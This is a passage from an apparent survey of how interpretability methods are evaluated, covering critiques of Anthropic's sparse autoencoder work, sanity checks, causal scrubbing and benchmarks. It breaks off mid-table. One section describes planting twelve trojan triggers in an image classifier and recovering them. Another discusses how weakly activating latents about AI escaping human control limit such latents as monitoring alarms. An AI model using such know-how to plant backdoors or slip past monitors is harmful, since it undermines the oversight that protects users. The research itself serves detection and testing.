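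Templeton and colleagues had warned against reading too much into the mere existence of latents for deception or bioweapons, because a model can represent lying without lying. They had also called the research very preliminary and said that they had chosen their four main examples for their straightforward interpretations. These cautions address part of the charge, but Casper was also worried about readers who would see only the headline claims. He objected to the promotional posts by Anthropic and its employees, and to a New York Times article timed to appear with the paper. He was starting to wonder if "safety washing", passing work off as safety research to win credit with the public and governments, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety did.

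Casper's main example of harm was a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem in AI. Cody Rushing, a commenter, thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for this, since Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability work, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed, and accused Andreessen Horowitz of telling bald-faced lies to major governments. Casper accepted these points as basically fair, but still thought that headline claims like Anthropic's contributed to the misconception. The memo already existed on the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out, so it could only have drawn on Anthropic's earlier publicity and is not evidence against that paper.

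Ryan Greenblatt's version of the complaint does not depend on anyone's motives. He thought other people had systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work, and that the team could do something about it. He thought overrating was especially bad in a field that hopes to test models for subtle and dangerous failures, because people might trust such a test too much. He wanted small tools that were actually useful, and thought they mattered more than further papers of this kind.

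### What the paper did test

Templeton and colleagues had set out to test whether SAEs would work on a large model, which was a different question from Casper's. Eight months earlier, their team had applied SAEs to a tiny single-layer model, and a major concern was that the method would not scale. Chris Leong, another commenter, thought Casper undervalued the answer. SAEs might have worked worse on large models, or better if large models rely less on superposition, and nobody could know without trying. Outsiders couldn't run this experiment themselves, though they could run many of those on Casper's list.

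The experiment did show that researchers could train an SAE on a commercial model and get latents with sensible labels. Templeton and colleagues also found that the training loss fell roughly as a power law as they used more compute. But the loss was only their proxy for dictionary quality, and the share of latents that never fired rose from about 2% in the smallest dictionary to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. None of this shows how useful SAEs are at any size. Leong partly came to a similar view, and said he would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no real progress on other kinds of testing within a year.

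Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked why the steering examples didn't count as a practical task. As he understood it, the case for them was that an SAE finds its directions without labels, which might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. Casper gave two reasons. The first was that Anthropic had worked "under a streetlight", meaning that its researchers had looked through the latents, found some that seemed meaningful, and then shown what those latents could do. He would have preferred them to start with a list of edits that someone else had drawn up, for example in the model-editing work of Meng and colleagues (2022), and see how many they could make.

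His second reason was that the steering wasn't compared with a baseline. People already had many ways to make specific changes to a model, including fine-tuning, choosing different training data, and steering with vectors that don't come from an SAE. Casper thought the comparison was necessary, though he admitted that a fair one would be awkward. An SAE needs a great deal of compute before the first edit and little for each edit after that, so the result depends on how many edits are made.

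Aaron Scher suggested a test that would need fewer resources in the same discussion. Anthropic had found latents related to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and benchmarks for sycophancy already existed. Researchers could have adjusted those latents and checked whether the model's benchmark score changed.

Scher also looked at a latent that Anthropic had labelled as the danger of an AI system escaping human control. Some texts that were plainly about that danger activated it only weakly. He admitted to cherry-picking his example, but it points to a problem with using latents as alarms. A high threshold would miss such texts, while a low one would cause false alarms, because Templeton and colleagues had found that latents are less specific at weaker activations. They were not too concerned about this, since the strongest activations have the most influence on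 the model's behaviour. That is reassuring for steering but not for alarms, which also have to detect relevant texts that activate the latent weakly.

### The second set of predictions

Casper tried again in October 2024, in the same post as his five tiers of rigour. This time he predicted what the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would do. He dropped the three easy items, and a result would now count only if the SAE was competitive with suitable baselines in a fair comparison. Seven of the eight new items correspond roughly to old ones:

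| Task for the SAE | May 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a harmful behaviour that its training data included | 25% | 60% |
| Find new inputs that make the model misbehave | – | 20% |
| Detect anomalies | 15% | 20% |
| Fix a harmful behaviour that its training data clearly did not include | 5% | 15% |
| Fine-tune the model through its latents | 20% | 15% |
| Make arbitrary edits | 5% | 15% |
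| Latent adversarial attacks or training | 10% | 10% |
| Protect against harmful behaviours that its training data did not include | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 165% |

So Casper had become more optimistic, even though the last paper had disappointed him and he had set a higher standard. Most of the increase comes from the first item. He had been hearing about people working on engineering applications and thought useful results might be close.

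Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the probabilities added up to far too much. He thought the sum should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from his own company. If his team got a good result on any one of the eight tasks, he said, it would probably write a paper about that task alone. It might also publish a general scientific check on SAEs, a negative result, or a use that wasn't on the list. He added that "the next paper" was a fragile criterion because it depended on what a team considered worth publishing by itself, and he recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date.

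Casper replied that he did expect the next paper to do 1.65 things on average, which didn't seem too crazy to him. But he saw Shah's point, and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well. Under his scoring rule, a paper that convincingly beat fine-tuning at removing a harmful behaviour, and did nothing else on the list, would still score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, hardly better than *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

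Another commenter defended the total by reading "the next paper" as the next big one, which would not be a negative result. Shah's team later published a negative result, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah and Nanda. The team released it as a collection of research snippets because it didn't think the material suited a paper. Read literally, Casper's criterion would therefore exclude it, although few publications were more relevant to what he wanted to know. A prediction about work published by a set date would have included it.

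### Two forecasting markets

The question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, asked whether at least eight of Casper's original ten items would have happened publicly by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. Its creator accepted that Anthropic had already done the first three, so researchers had a year to do five of the other seven. At one point before the deadline, the market probability of YES was 16%. The question resolved NO on 2 June.

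This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only 18 people had traded. The creator presumed that the eight items had not happened, then waited briefly for objections. The threshold was also so high that the answer would have been NO even if researchers had done four of the seven harder items, which would have been a great success for SAEs.

Nanda set a much lower threshold in a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site. He asked whether, within a year, anyone would use SAEs or a similar method to beat the baselines on a downstream task at least once. When Casper wrote his October post, forecasters put the chance at 63%. He found this surprisingly low and said he would bet on a higher number. He also praised Nanda's rules for what would count, and guessed that Nanda's own team was already trying to produce such a result.

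It was, but the work by Smith and colleagues gave Casper little reason for his optimism. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues gave him little reason either. That study, which Nanda also co-authored, found no consistent gain from adding SAEs to existing probing methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that such negative results concern acting on concepts people already have in mind, and that SAEs are much better at discovering concepts nobody has thought of. Most of Casper's items were about changing a model or detecting something in it. A paper that used an SAE to find a surprising fact about a model but fixed nothing would have earned almost no credit on either of his lists.

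## Checks on whether an explanation is true of the network

Several groups have tested whether explanations of a model are true, separately from whether they are useful. The simplest test is prediction, because someone who understands what a neuron responds to should be able to guess which new inputs will activate it.

### People predicting neurons

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict which images activate feature maps in InceptionV1. Each feature map applies one pattern detector at every position in an image. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little, and chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either ordinary photographs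 or synthetic images made by feature visualisation. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images.

Without reference images, the ten participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and were about 3.7 seconds slower with synthetic images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. With only one reference image, participants scored about 65% when it was synthetic and 73% when it was a photograph. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

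The same experiments also bear on whether feature visualisation works only on cherry-picked examples. The method's inventors had singled out some of the feature maps as especially interpretable, and the others were random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked ones, but the difference wasn't significant. A test with ten participants could easily miss a modest effect, but there was no sign that the method worked only on the hand-picked feature maps. Even on those, photographs helped people more than feature visualisations did.

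Photographs had one advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. They also chose test images from the extremes of each feature map's range to get the best possible performance, so people would probably do worse on less clear-cut cases. People can also predict without being able to explain. When the researchers looked through individual feature maps, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't tell how.

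A label can also hold on one dataset and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a large set of sentences through Google's language model BERT and picked a neuron in its final layer. The sentences that activated it most shared an obvious pattern. When they used sentences from a different dataset, the same neuron seemed to mean something else.

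Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences. For example, if a neuron responds moderately to both battles and recipes, its top sentences will all be about battles in a collection of history articles and all about recipes in a collection of household tips. Either list would look like strong evidence for a simple label. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to use several datasets. The experiments on InceptionV1 could not have detected this problem, because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection.

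### Causal scrubbing

An explanation can perfectly predict when a neuron fires without showing how the rest of the network uses that neuron's output. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research published causal scrubbing, a method for testing claims about a whole computation. If a hypothesis correctly identifies which activations matter, researchers should be able to replace the others with activations from different inputs without hurting the network's performance much.

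Suppose a network sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. A researcher thinks that it relies on neuron A, which detects words of praise, and that neuron B plays no part. She would test this as follows:

1. She writes the hypothesis as a diagram of which parts matter, what each one computes and where it sends the result. Here, praise in the text determines A, and A determines the verdict.
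2. She runs the network on a review that contains praise.
3. She replaces B's activation with its value on a random review, since B supposedly doesn't matter.
4. She replaces A's activation with its value on another random review that contains praise. If A carries only that one fact, any such review should do. In a deeper network, she would apply the same rule to whatever feeds into A, and so on back to the input.
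5. She lets the network finish, repeats this for many reviews with and without praise, and measures the accuracy.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and swapping everything at random would give 50%, the network has kept 30 of its 40 points above chance, or 75%. The loss may mean that B matters after all, or that A distinguishes "superb" from "hardly superb", which the hypothesis ignores. Researchers could instead set the supposedly unimportant activations to zero, but those activations may never be zero in normal use, and the network could fail for that reason alone. Swapped activations come from real inputs, though their combination may still be unusual.

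The Redwood researchers tested the standard account of how a small language model repeats earlier text, which many people already found convincing. The simple version lost much of the model's performance, and they had to refine it. But a hypothesis can score well without explaining anything. If it holds that every neuron matters and carries every detail of its input, it permits no swaps, so it preserves 100% of the performance. A score therefore means little without some account of how much the hypothesis rules out. Two mistakes in a hypothesis can also cancel each other out.

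Casper's warning that pruning can create a circuit the network never used applies here too. Causal scrubbing helps much more if a researcher commits to a hypothesis about what each part computes before she sees the score than if she tries thousands of hypotheses and keeps the best. She can also remove the circuit from the intact network and see how the network's performance changes. When Wang and colleagues did this with their circuit in GPT-2 small, the model got worse at choosing the right name, but the circuit didn't account for all of its performance. A researcher could also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search found an equally good circuit there, finding one in the trained network would be poor evidence that the trained network uses it.

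### Automated scores for latents

Nobody can test a million latents by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected up to 15 texts that most strongly activated a latent and asked GPT-4o-mini to briefly describe what the texts shared. A separate copy of the model then read the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so random guessing scores about 0.5. In other versions, the model estimates how strongly the latent activates on each text, and researchers correlate its estimates with the real activations.

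The even split makes the test easier than it looks. Suppose a latent fires on one text in a thousand, and its description gives the right answer for 90% of the texts that activate it and 90% of those that don't. The description scores 0.9. But out of 100,000 ordinary texts, it would correctly pick out 90 and wrongly pick out 9,990, so more than 99% of the texts it picked out would not activate the latent.

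Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two tests that require finer distinctions. In the first, Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. The researchers find a latent that fires on only one of them, show Claude other texts that activate it, and ask which sentence it fires on. They had noticed that a "flower" latent, for example, might respond to a description of one kind of flower and ignore another. In the second test, Claude sees examples for two latents and must decide which one a new text activates. This is hard when a dictionary contains clusters of latents with nearly the same meaning.

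Anthropic's team kept three of many possible versions of these scores because those three improved reliably as the SAE's training loss fell, and the researchers had a strong prior belief that a lower loss meant better latents. That was a reasonable way to weed out noisy measures, but the remaining scores can't provide independent evidence that a lower loss makes latents more interpretable. Anthropic used them to compare SAE designs and found that several newer designs beat the original, but that the scores were too coarse to rank the newer ones against each other.

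### Frequent latents

Researchers usually report the average score over a random sample of latents. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this can mislead, because some latents fire far more often than others. For example, take an invented SAE with 1,000 latents:

| Latents | Share of tokens on which each fires | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| 990 rare ones | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 frequent ones | 20% | 0.1 |

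The plain average is (990 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 1,000, or about 0.89, which looks excellent. To weight by frequency, multiply each latent's score by the share of tokens on which it fires, add up the results, and divide by the sum of those shares:

(990 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.1) / (990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

The second figure is closer to what someone using this SAE would experience. About three latents fire on an average token, and two of them have bad descriptions.

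Smith and colleagues found that real latents did tend to be less interpretable the more often they fired. They saw no clear pattern across SAE designs in plain averages, but in weighted averages, nearly all the designs became less interpretable as more latents fired on each token.

Smith and colleagues then changed the sparsity penalty to discourage latents that fire on more than about a tenth of tokens. Weighted scores tended to improve, but they warned that training might simply have split each obscure latent into several rarer, equally obscure ones. A commenter on their post added that some frequent latents might be parts of a real multidimensional structure, which would look meaningless when examined one direction at a time. In that case, splitting them could raise the interpretability score while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

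### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method gives equally good results on a network that has never learned anything, those results can't show that it has found something the network learned. Computer vision researchers had already used this check on saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to SAEs, using language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three randomised versions:

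- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each block of weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place. These are the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation.

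A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and had to judge from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. On the largest model, accuracy for the trained version overlapped with accuracy for the randomised versions, which couldn't predict text at all. The control stayed near chance.

A random network can have interpretable latents because it does the same arithmetic every time, even if that arithmetic is meaningless. A word that goes in with a distinctive vector therefore tends to come out with one. One latent in an untrained Pythia model fired on the word "papers" and was correctly described as being about that word. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may be faithfully capturing the little that a random network does, which is to preserve or sharpen the structure of its input. The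 untrained layers that helped Alain and Bengio's probes are a similar case. So the result undermines the inference from a high average score to a learned computation, but it doesn't discredit the labels.

Heap and colleagues also found that entropy, used to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, did distinguish trained from randomised networks. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract. In the randomised models it stayed lower, and latents that fired on many different tokens usually had poor descriptions. Only the trained models had latents that fired on a wide range of tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

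Earlier results were more favourable to the automated scores. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, where randomised versions scored relatively low, but it narrowed as the models got bigger. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts don't necessarily correspond to rare features of the input, as words do.

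### Dictionaries that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised the SAE. They compared normal SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training. Only the encoder can adapt to them.
- A frozen encoder keeps random directions for detecting patterns. Training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary.
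- A soft-frozen decoder can change its dictionary directions a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained them on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in each SAE, and later on Meta's Llama-3-8B. For one popular design, with about 160 latents active per token at layer 12 of Gemma, the average results over three runs were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
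|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, researchers swap selected latents between two cities. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

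On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Their abstract reports baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained SAEs on both. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither did as well on both tests. They also ran 30 statistical comparisons for each measure across models, layers and designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining cases are weak evidence that the baselines and trained SAEs are equal. Some tests could hardly have found a difference. At layer 19 of Gemma,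 for example, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing.

The baselines are also less random than their name suggests, because training still shapes half or more of each one. The soft-frozen decoder has the most freedom. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training can choose freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random dictionary has practically no chance of starting within this distance of any particular concept's direction, so no latent could end up matching the concept exactly. But u could point almost straight at it, which would give the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. That is a lot of room to learn something. They partly answer this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which cuts the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31.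 Probing then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

A respectable score on these tests still doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, because frozen dictionaries that can't contain those concepts score fairly close to it. A dictionary's size alone probably helps its score. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs, and suggest requiring new designs to beat the frozen ones by a wide margin. Smith and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about SAEs, wrote in 2025 that SAEs find far more structure than expected by chance.

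### True explanations that don't help

An explanation could pass all of these checks and still be useless. The "papers" latent has an accurate description, but it is hard to think of a problem it would help solve. A less obvious case comes from a comment on Smith and colleagues' post, which reported that SAE latents did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. The commenter imagined that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful", which agrees with the human idea of harmful about 98% of the time. A latent that captured this concept perfectly would be a true explanation of the model, and might be what someone needs to predict which requests the model will refuse. But it could still be worse at detecting harmful requests than a probe trained directly on human labels.

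## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody can say whether a language model has a concept like "schmarmful", so a researcher who proposes such a label has nothing to check it against. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting something known in a network, such as a fault or a whole program, and checking which methods recover it.

### Twelve trojans

Casper's first benchmark followed his rule that an interpretability tool should do something useful, in this case find a bug. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, took a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained it further on data with a few deliberately wrong labels. This planted twelve trojans, four of each kind:

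| Kind | Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | With a smiley face, anything becomes a bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture or pattern applied to the whole photograph | With elephant skin, anything becomes ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | With a fork, anything becomes a cicada | 31–43% |

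Half of the patch and style trojans affected only one class of photograph. For example, adding a strawberry to a photograph of a red wolf made the network label it a goose. Casper and his co-authors included these trojans because real failures often come from a combination of features. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so its test score was little help in detecting the problem.

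Casper and colleagues gave nine interpretability methods the network and the class that it wrongly outputs, and each method had to produce pictures of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which optimised an image to activate either the output neuron of the wrong class or inner neurons that feed into it. TABOR came from computer security, where people use it to reconstruct triggers. Another method optimised the pixels of a patch until the network misclassified any photograph the patch was on. The last three came from Casper's earlier research. Two of them used an image generator to make patches that looked more like real objects. The third, SNAFUE, searched a large collection of natural images for those that produced activations similar to those from the generated patches.

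Each method made 100 images for every trojan, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. For each method, a different group of 100 people saw these images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

The best of the nine methods averaged 49%, which became the record for later researchers to beat. TABOR showed no convincing sign of success, and three of the four feature visualisation methods also did poorly. Casper's three methods did best individually. Showing people all the images together did better still, though not by a statistically significant margin. Nothing worked for the style trojans. The methods succeeded on different trojans in ways that were hard to predict, so Casper and colleagues recommended building a varied toolbox instead of looking for one best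 method.

Visualising inner neurons helped less than visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons recognise a trigger together, while each also responds to many irrelevant things. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn about a network's overall behaviour from a few of its neurons.

The scores have some weaknesses. People had to choose an option even when the images were useless, and they may not have chosen at random. TABOR's images looked like noise, but the noise sometimes resembled the right answer more than the wrong ones. The benchmark's designers also invented the three top-scoring methods. They published the images and code, which lets others check the work, but reconstructing a trigger is a task that suits methods already designed to make triggers.

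### Methods that need a dataset

The benchmark could not include dataset exemplars or saliency maps. Both show how a network handles inputs that the user already has, so they can't reveal a trigger that isn't among those inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes the benchmark realistic, because people most need help with the bugs that their test data miss.

The researchers still tested 16 saliency methods on an easier task. Each method received photographs with the patch already in place and only had to highlight it. The researchers then measured how well the highlighted area matched the patch's true position. Their baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Most of the saliency methods struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers parts of a photograph to see how the output changes, did so consistently.

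The reason for excluding exemplars applies to the patch and style trojans, but much less to the natural ones. To plant the fork trojan, Casper and colleagues relabelled ImageNet photographs that already contained forks, about one in every 1,500. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, about 33 of those contain one, and the trojan would make the network label about ten of them as cicadas. Someone looking through the photographs labelled as cicadas might notice a surprising number of forks. Looking through photographs this way would have been a good baseline for a third of the benchmark, especially since photographs had worked better than feature visualisation in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues.

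### The 2024 competition

Casper and others turned the benchmark into a public competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the original twelve trojans, or find four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with an adapted version of one of Casper's generator methods. Moore and colleagues came second, according to the competition page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Their method reconstructed a trigger, used another model to describe it in words, and drew a clearer picture from the description. Nicolson came third with a method that produced words instead of pictures. He translated concept names into directions in the network's activation space and measured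 how strongly each direction pushed the output towards the wrong class.

The results for the secret trojans, with five teams guessing, were:

| Secret trigger | Wrong class | How often the trigger worked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | 4 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | 3 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | 3 |

One wrong guess for the last trojan was boxing gloves. A network trained on ordinary photographs may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, so the method had probably found a real association that nobody had planted. Tagade and Rumbelow, who came fourth in the main contest, described the same difficulty. When they optimised images for the wrong class, its strong natural features tended to hide the trojan.

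Only Yun's team and Nicolson found all four triggers, and both compared the network with a clean one. Nicolson ranked concepts by how much more they affected the trojaned network than a standard ImageNet network. This was sensible, since the rules allowed any means necessary. But an engineer looking for a natural fault usually has no copy of the network without that fault.

By the end of the competition, at least one method had helped people find every patch and natural-feature trojan. The style trojans were still too hard to find. Casper and Yun's report does not settle whether current methods can't interpret such triggers or survey participants can't recognise them from pictures.

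### Two networks to reverse-engineer

In February 2023, in part VII of his sequence, Casper set mechanistic researchers a problem that, unlike the trojan benchmark, required them to explain how a network works. He invented two rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and challenged people to recover the rules from the networks. He chose the problems himself because he had complained that researchers chose ones their methods could solve. He and Neel Nanda offered to donate a total of $1,500 to charity for the solutions.

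Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, with a qualification in the second case. Each took them about 24 working hours, plus a few days to test and write up the results.

The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes with about 96% accuracy. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) plotted the activations of its last hidden layer and found that they formed a V. They then used feature visualisation and found that many neurons in the layer responded either to a particular handwritten "1" or to its photographic negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn counted 48 neurons that responded to the "1", 31 that responded to the negative and 121 that did nothing. The network output class 1 if either active group responded strongly, and class 0 otherwise.

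Casper's actual rule used the distance between each image and that same "1", adding up the differences between their pixels. Very similar and very different images went into class 1 and the rest into class 0. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had instead multiplied the images together pixel by pixel, after subtracting 0.5 from the "1". The two measures look different but are almost the same. If aᵢ are the pixels of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every pixel cᵢ of the "1" is either black or white, then

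Σ |aᵢ − cᵢ| = Σ cᵢ − 2 Σ aᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so a cut-off on one measure corresponds to a cut-off on the other. Real digits have some grey pixels, which makes the match approximate.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels. They also tested their account of the neurons with causal scrubbing, swapping activations between images wherever the account allowed it, and 93–94% of the labels stayed the same. Chance was about 50%, so the network kept roughly 87% of its above-chance performance. They had earlier set the supposed "anti-1" neurons to zero, which pushed almost every image into class 1. This misled them at first because zero was not those neurons' resting value.

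Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted publishing the image of the "1" as a hint, because it allowed one person to find the rule by trying inputs on the network without looking inside it. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. Still, recovering the rule did not by itself show that anyone had needed mechanistic methods.

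The second network was a transformer, the design used for language models, with one layer. It took two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and output 0 or 1. Casper deliberately made the labeling rule awkward. The total started at zero, and the rule added 3 if x² < 200√y, subtracted 2 if y² < 600√x, added a term based on a remainder after division by 8, and sometimes added another 5.5. The label was 0 if the total was negative and 1 otherwise.

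Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this in the network. The part that lets a transformer vary how it combines its inputs, called attention, hardly mattered, and they could fix it at its average and still get the correct label 92.7% of the time. The rest of the network approximately output 1 when

a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

where a, b, c and d are learned lists with one entry for each token, and s and t are thresholds. These four lists contain 456 numbers and reproduce about 91.5% of the network's answers to all 12,769 possible pairs. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing on the full network, about 94% of its answers survived. They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes that the rule makes on a grid of x and y, and filled in the gaps. So they could not read Casper's rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

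Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He agreed that understanding the network mattered most, but he still saw the missing rule as a limitation. He thought too much work on convenient examples had encouraged the idea that networks learn neat programs. If they mostly interpolate between training examples, researchers shouldn't expect to find such programs, and understanding a network might teach them little about the subject it was trained on. He also wanted to know why the network's mistakes clustered around curved boundaries in the grid.

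One network is limited evidence for this conclusion. Casper had made the rule so arbitrary that the network was unlikely to learn it, and the first network did learn a fairly neat solution. But the challenge exposed a difficulty for any test of this kind, because a network may not run the program that produced its training labels. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*, a later independent analysis, described the same transformer in more detail and rather differently. The two accounts may be compatible, but we can't use Casper's rule to decide between them.

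### Networks with a known program inside

A researcher can write a program directly into a network's weights instead of training the network and hoping that it learns the program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this. Suppose someone wants a transformer that reads letters and reports what fraction so far have been "x". She writes one step that marks every "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a second that averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr turns the first step into weights that act on each letter separately and the second into an attention head, which gathers information from earlier letters. She then knows what each part of the network does and can check whether an interpretability method identifies it correctly.

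Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Lindner and colleagues list realism, efficiency and the range of programs these networks can express as limitations, and they don't expect anyone to ever compile a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the networks more natural while keeping the known program. It contains 86 small transformers, most of them based on Tracr programs. In outline, the training works like this:

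1. Take a program and decide which part of an ordinary transformer should carry out each step.
2. Run the transformer on two inputs and swap the activations of one such part between them.
3. Swap the results of the corresponding step in the program.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights if its output differs from the program's.
5. Also adjust them if swapping a part that is supposed to be irrelevant changes the output.

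The last step makes the training "strict". Without it, the transformer can produce the right answers partly through components outside the intended circuit, and a method that correctly reported those components would score lower. *InterpBench* found experimentally that the strict version implemented the programs correctly and that the older version did not.

The benchmark was then used to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It was substantially better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to decide what to keep. But it was not statistically better than edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to estimate how much every connection matters. This is useful because ACDC's one-by-one search gets very slow on large networks. Without a known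 circuit, researchers would have had trouble telling which method was right when their results differed.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests methods on ordinary language models. Two of its four main tasks were already common in the field: arithmetic and indirect object identification, such as working out whom John gave the milk to. They chose the other two, a simple multiple-choice task and a set of science questions, because mechanistic interpretability researchers had not studied them. This partly answers Casper's complaint about convenient tasks.

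Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks in real language models, so MIB's first track, on finding circuits, uses faithfulness. This is the recovered-performance ratio from the dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and others, measured with all connections outside the circuit disabled. The ratio depends on the circuit's size, since keeping every connection gives a perfect score. MIB therefore tests circuits of many sizes from each method and takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size.

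For example, suppose two methods produce these circuits, and that faithfulness rises in straight lines from zero and between the sizes shown:

| Share of connections kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
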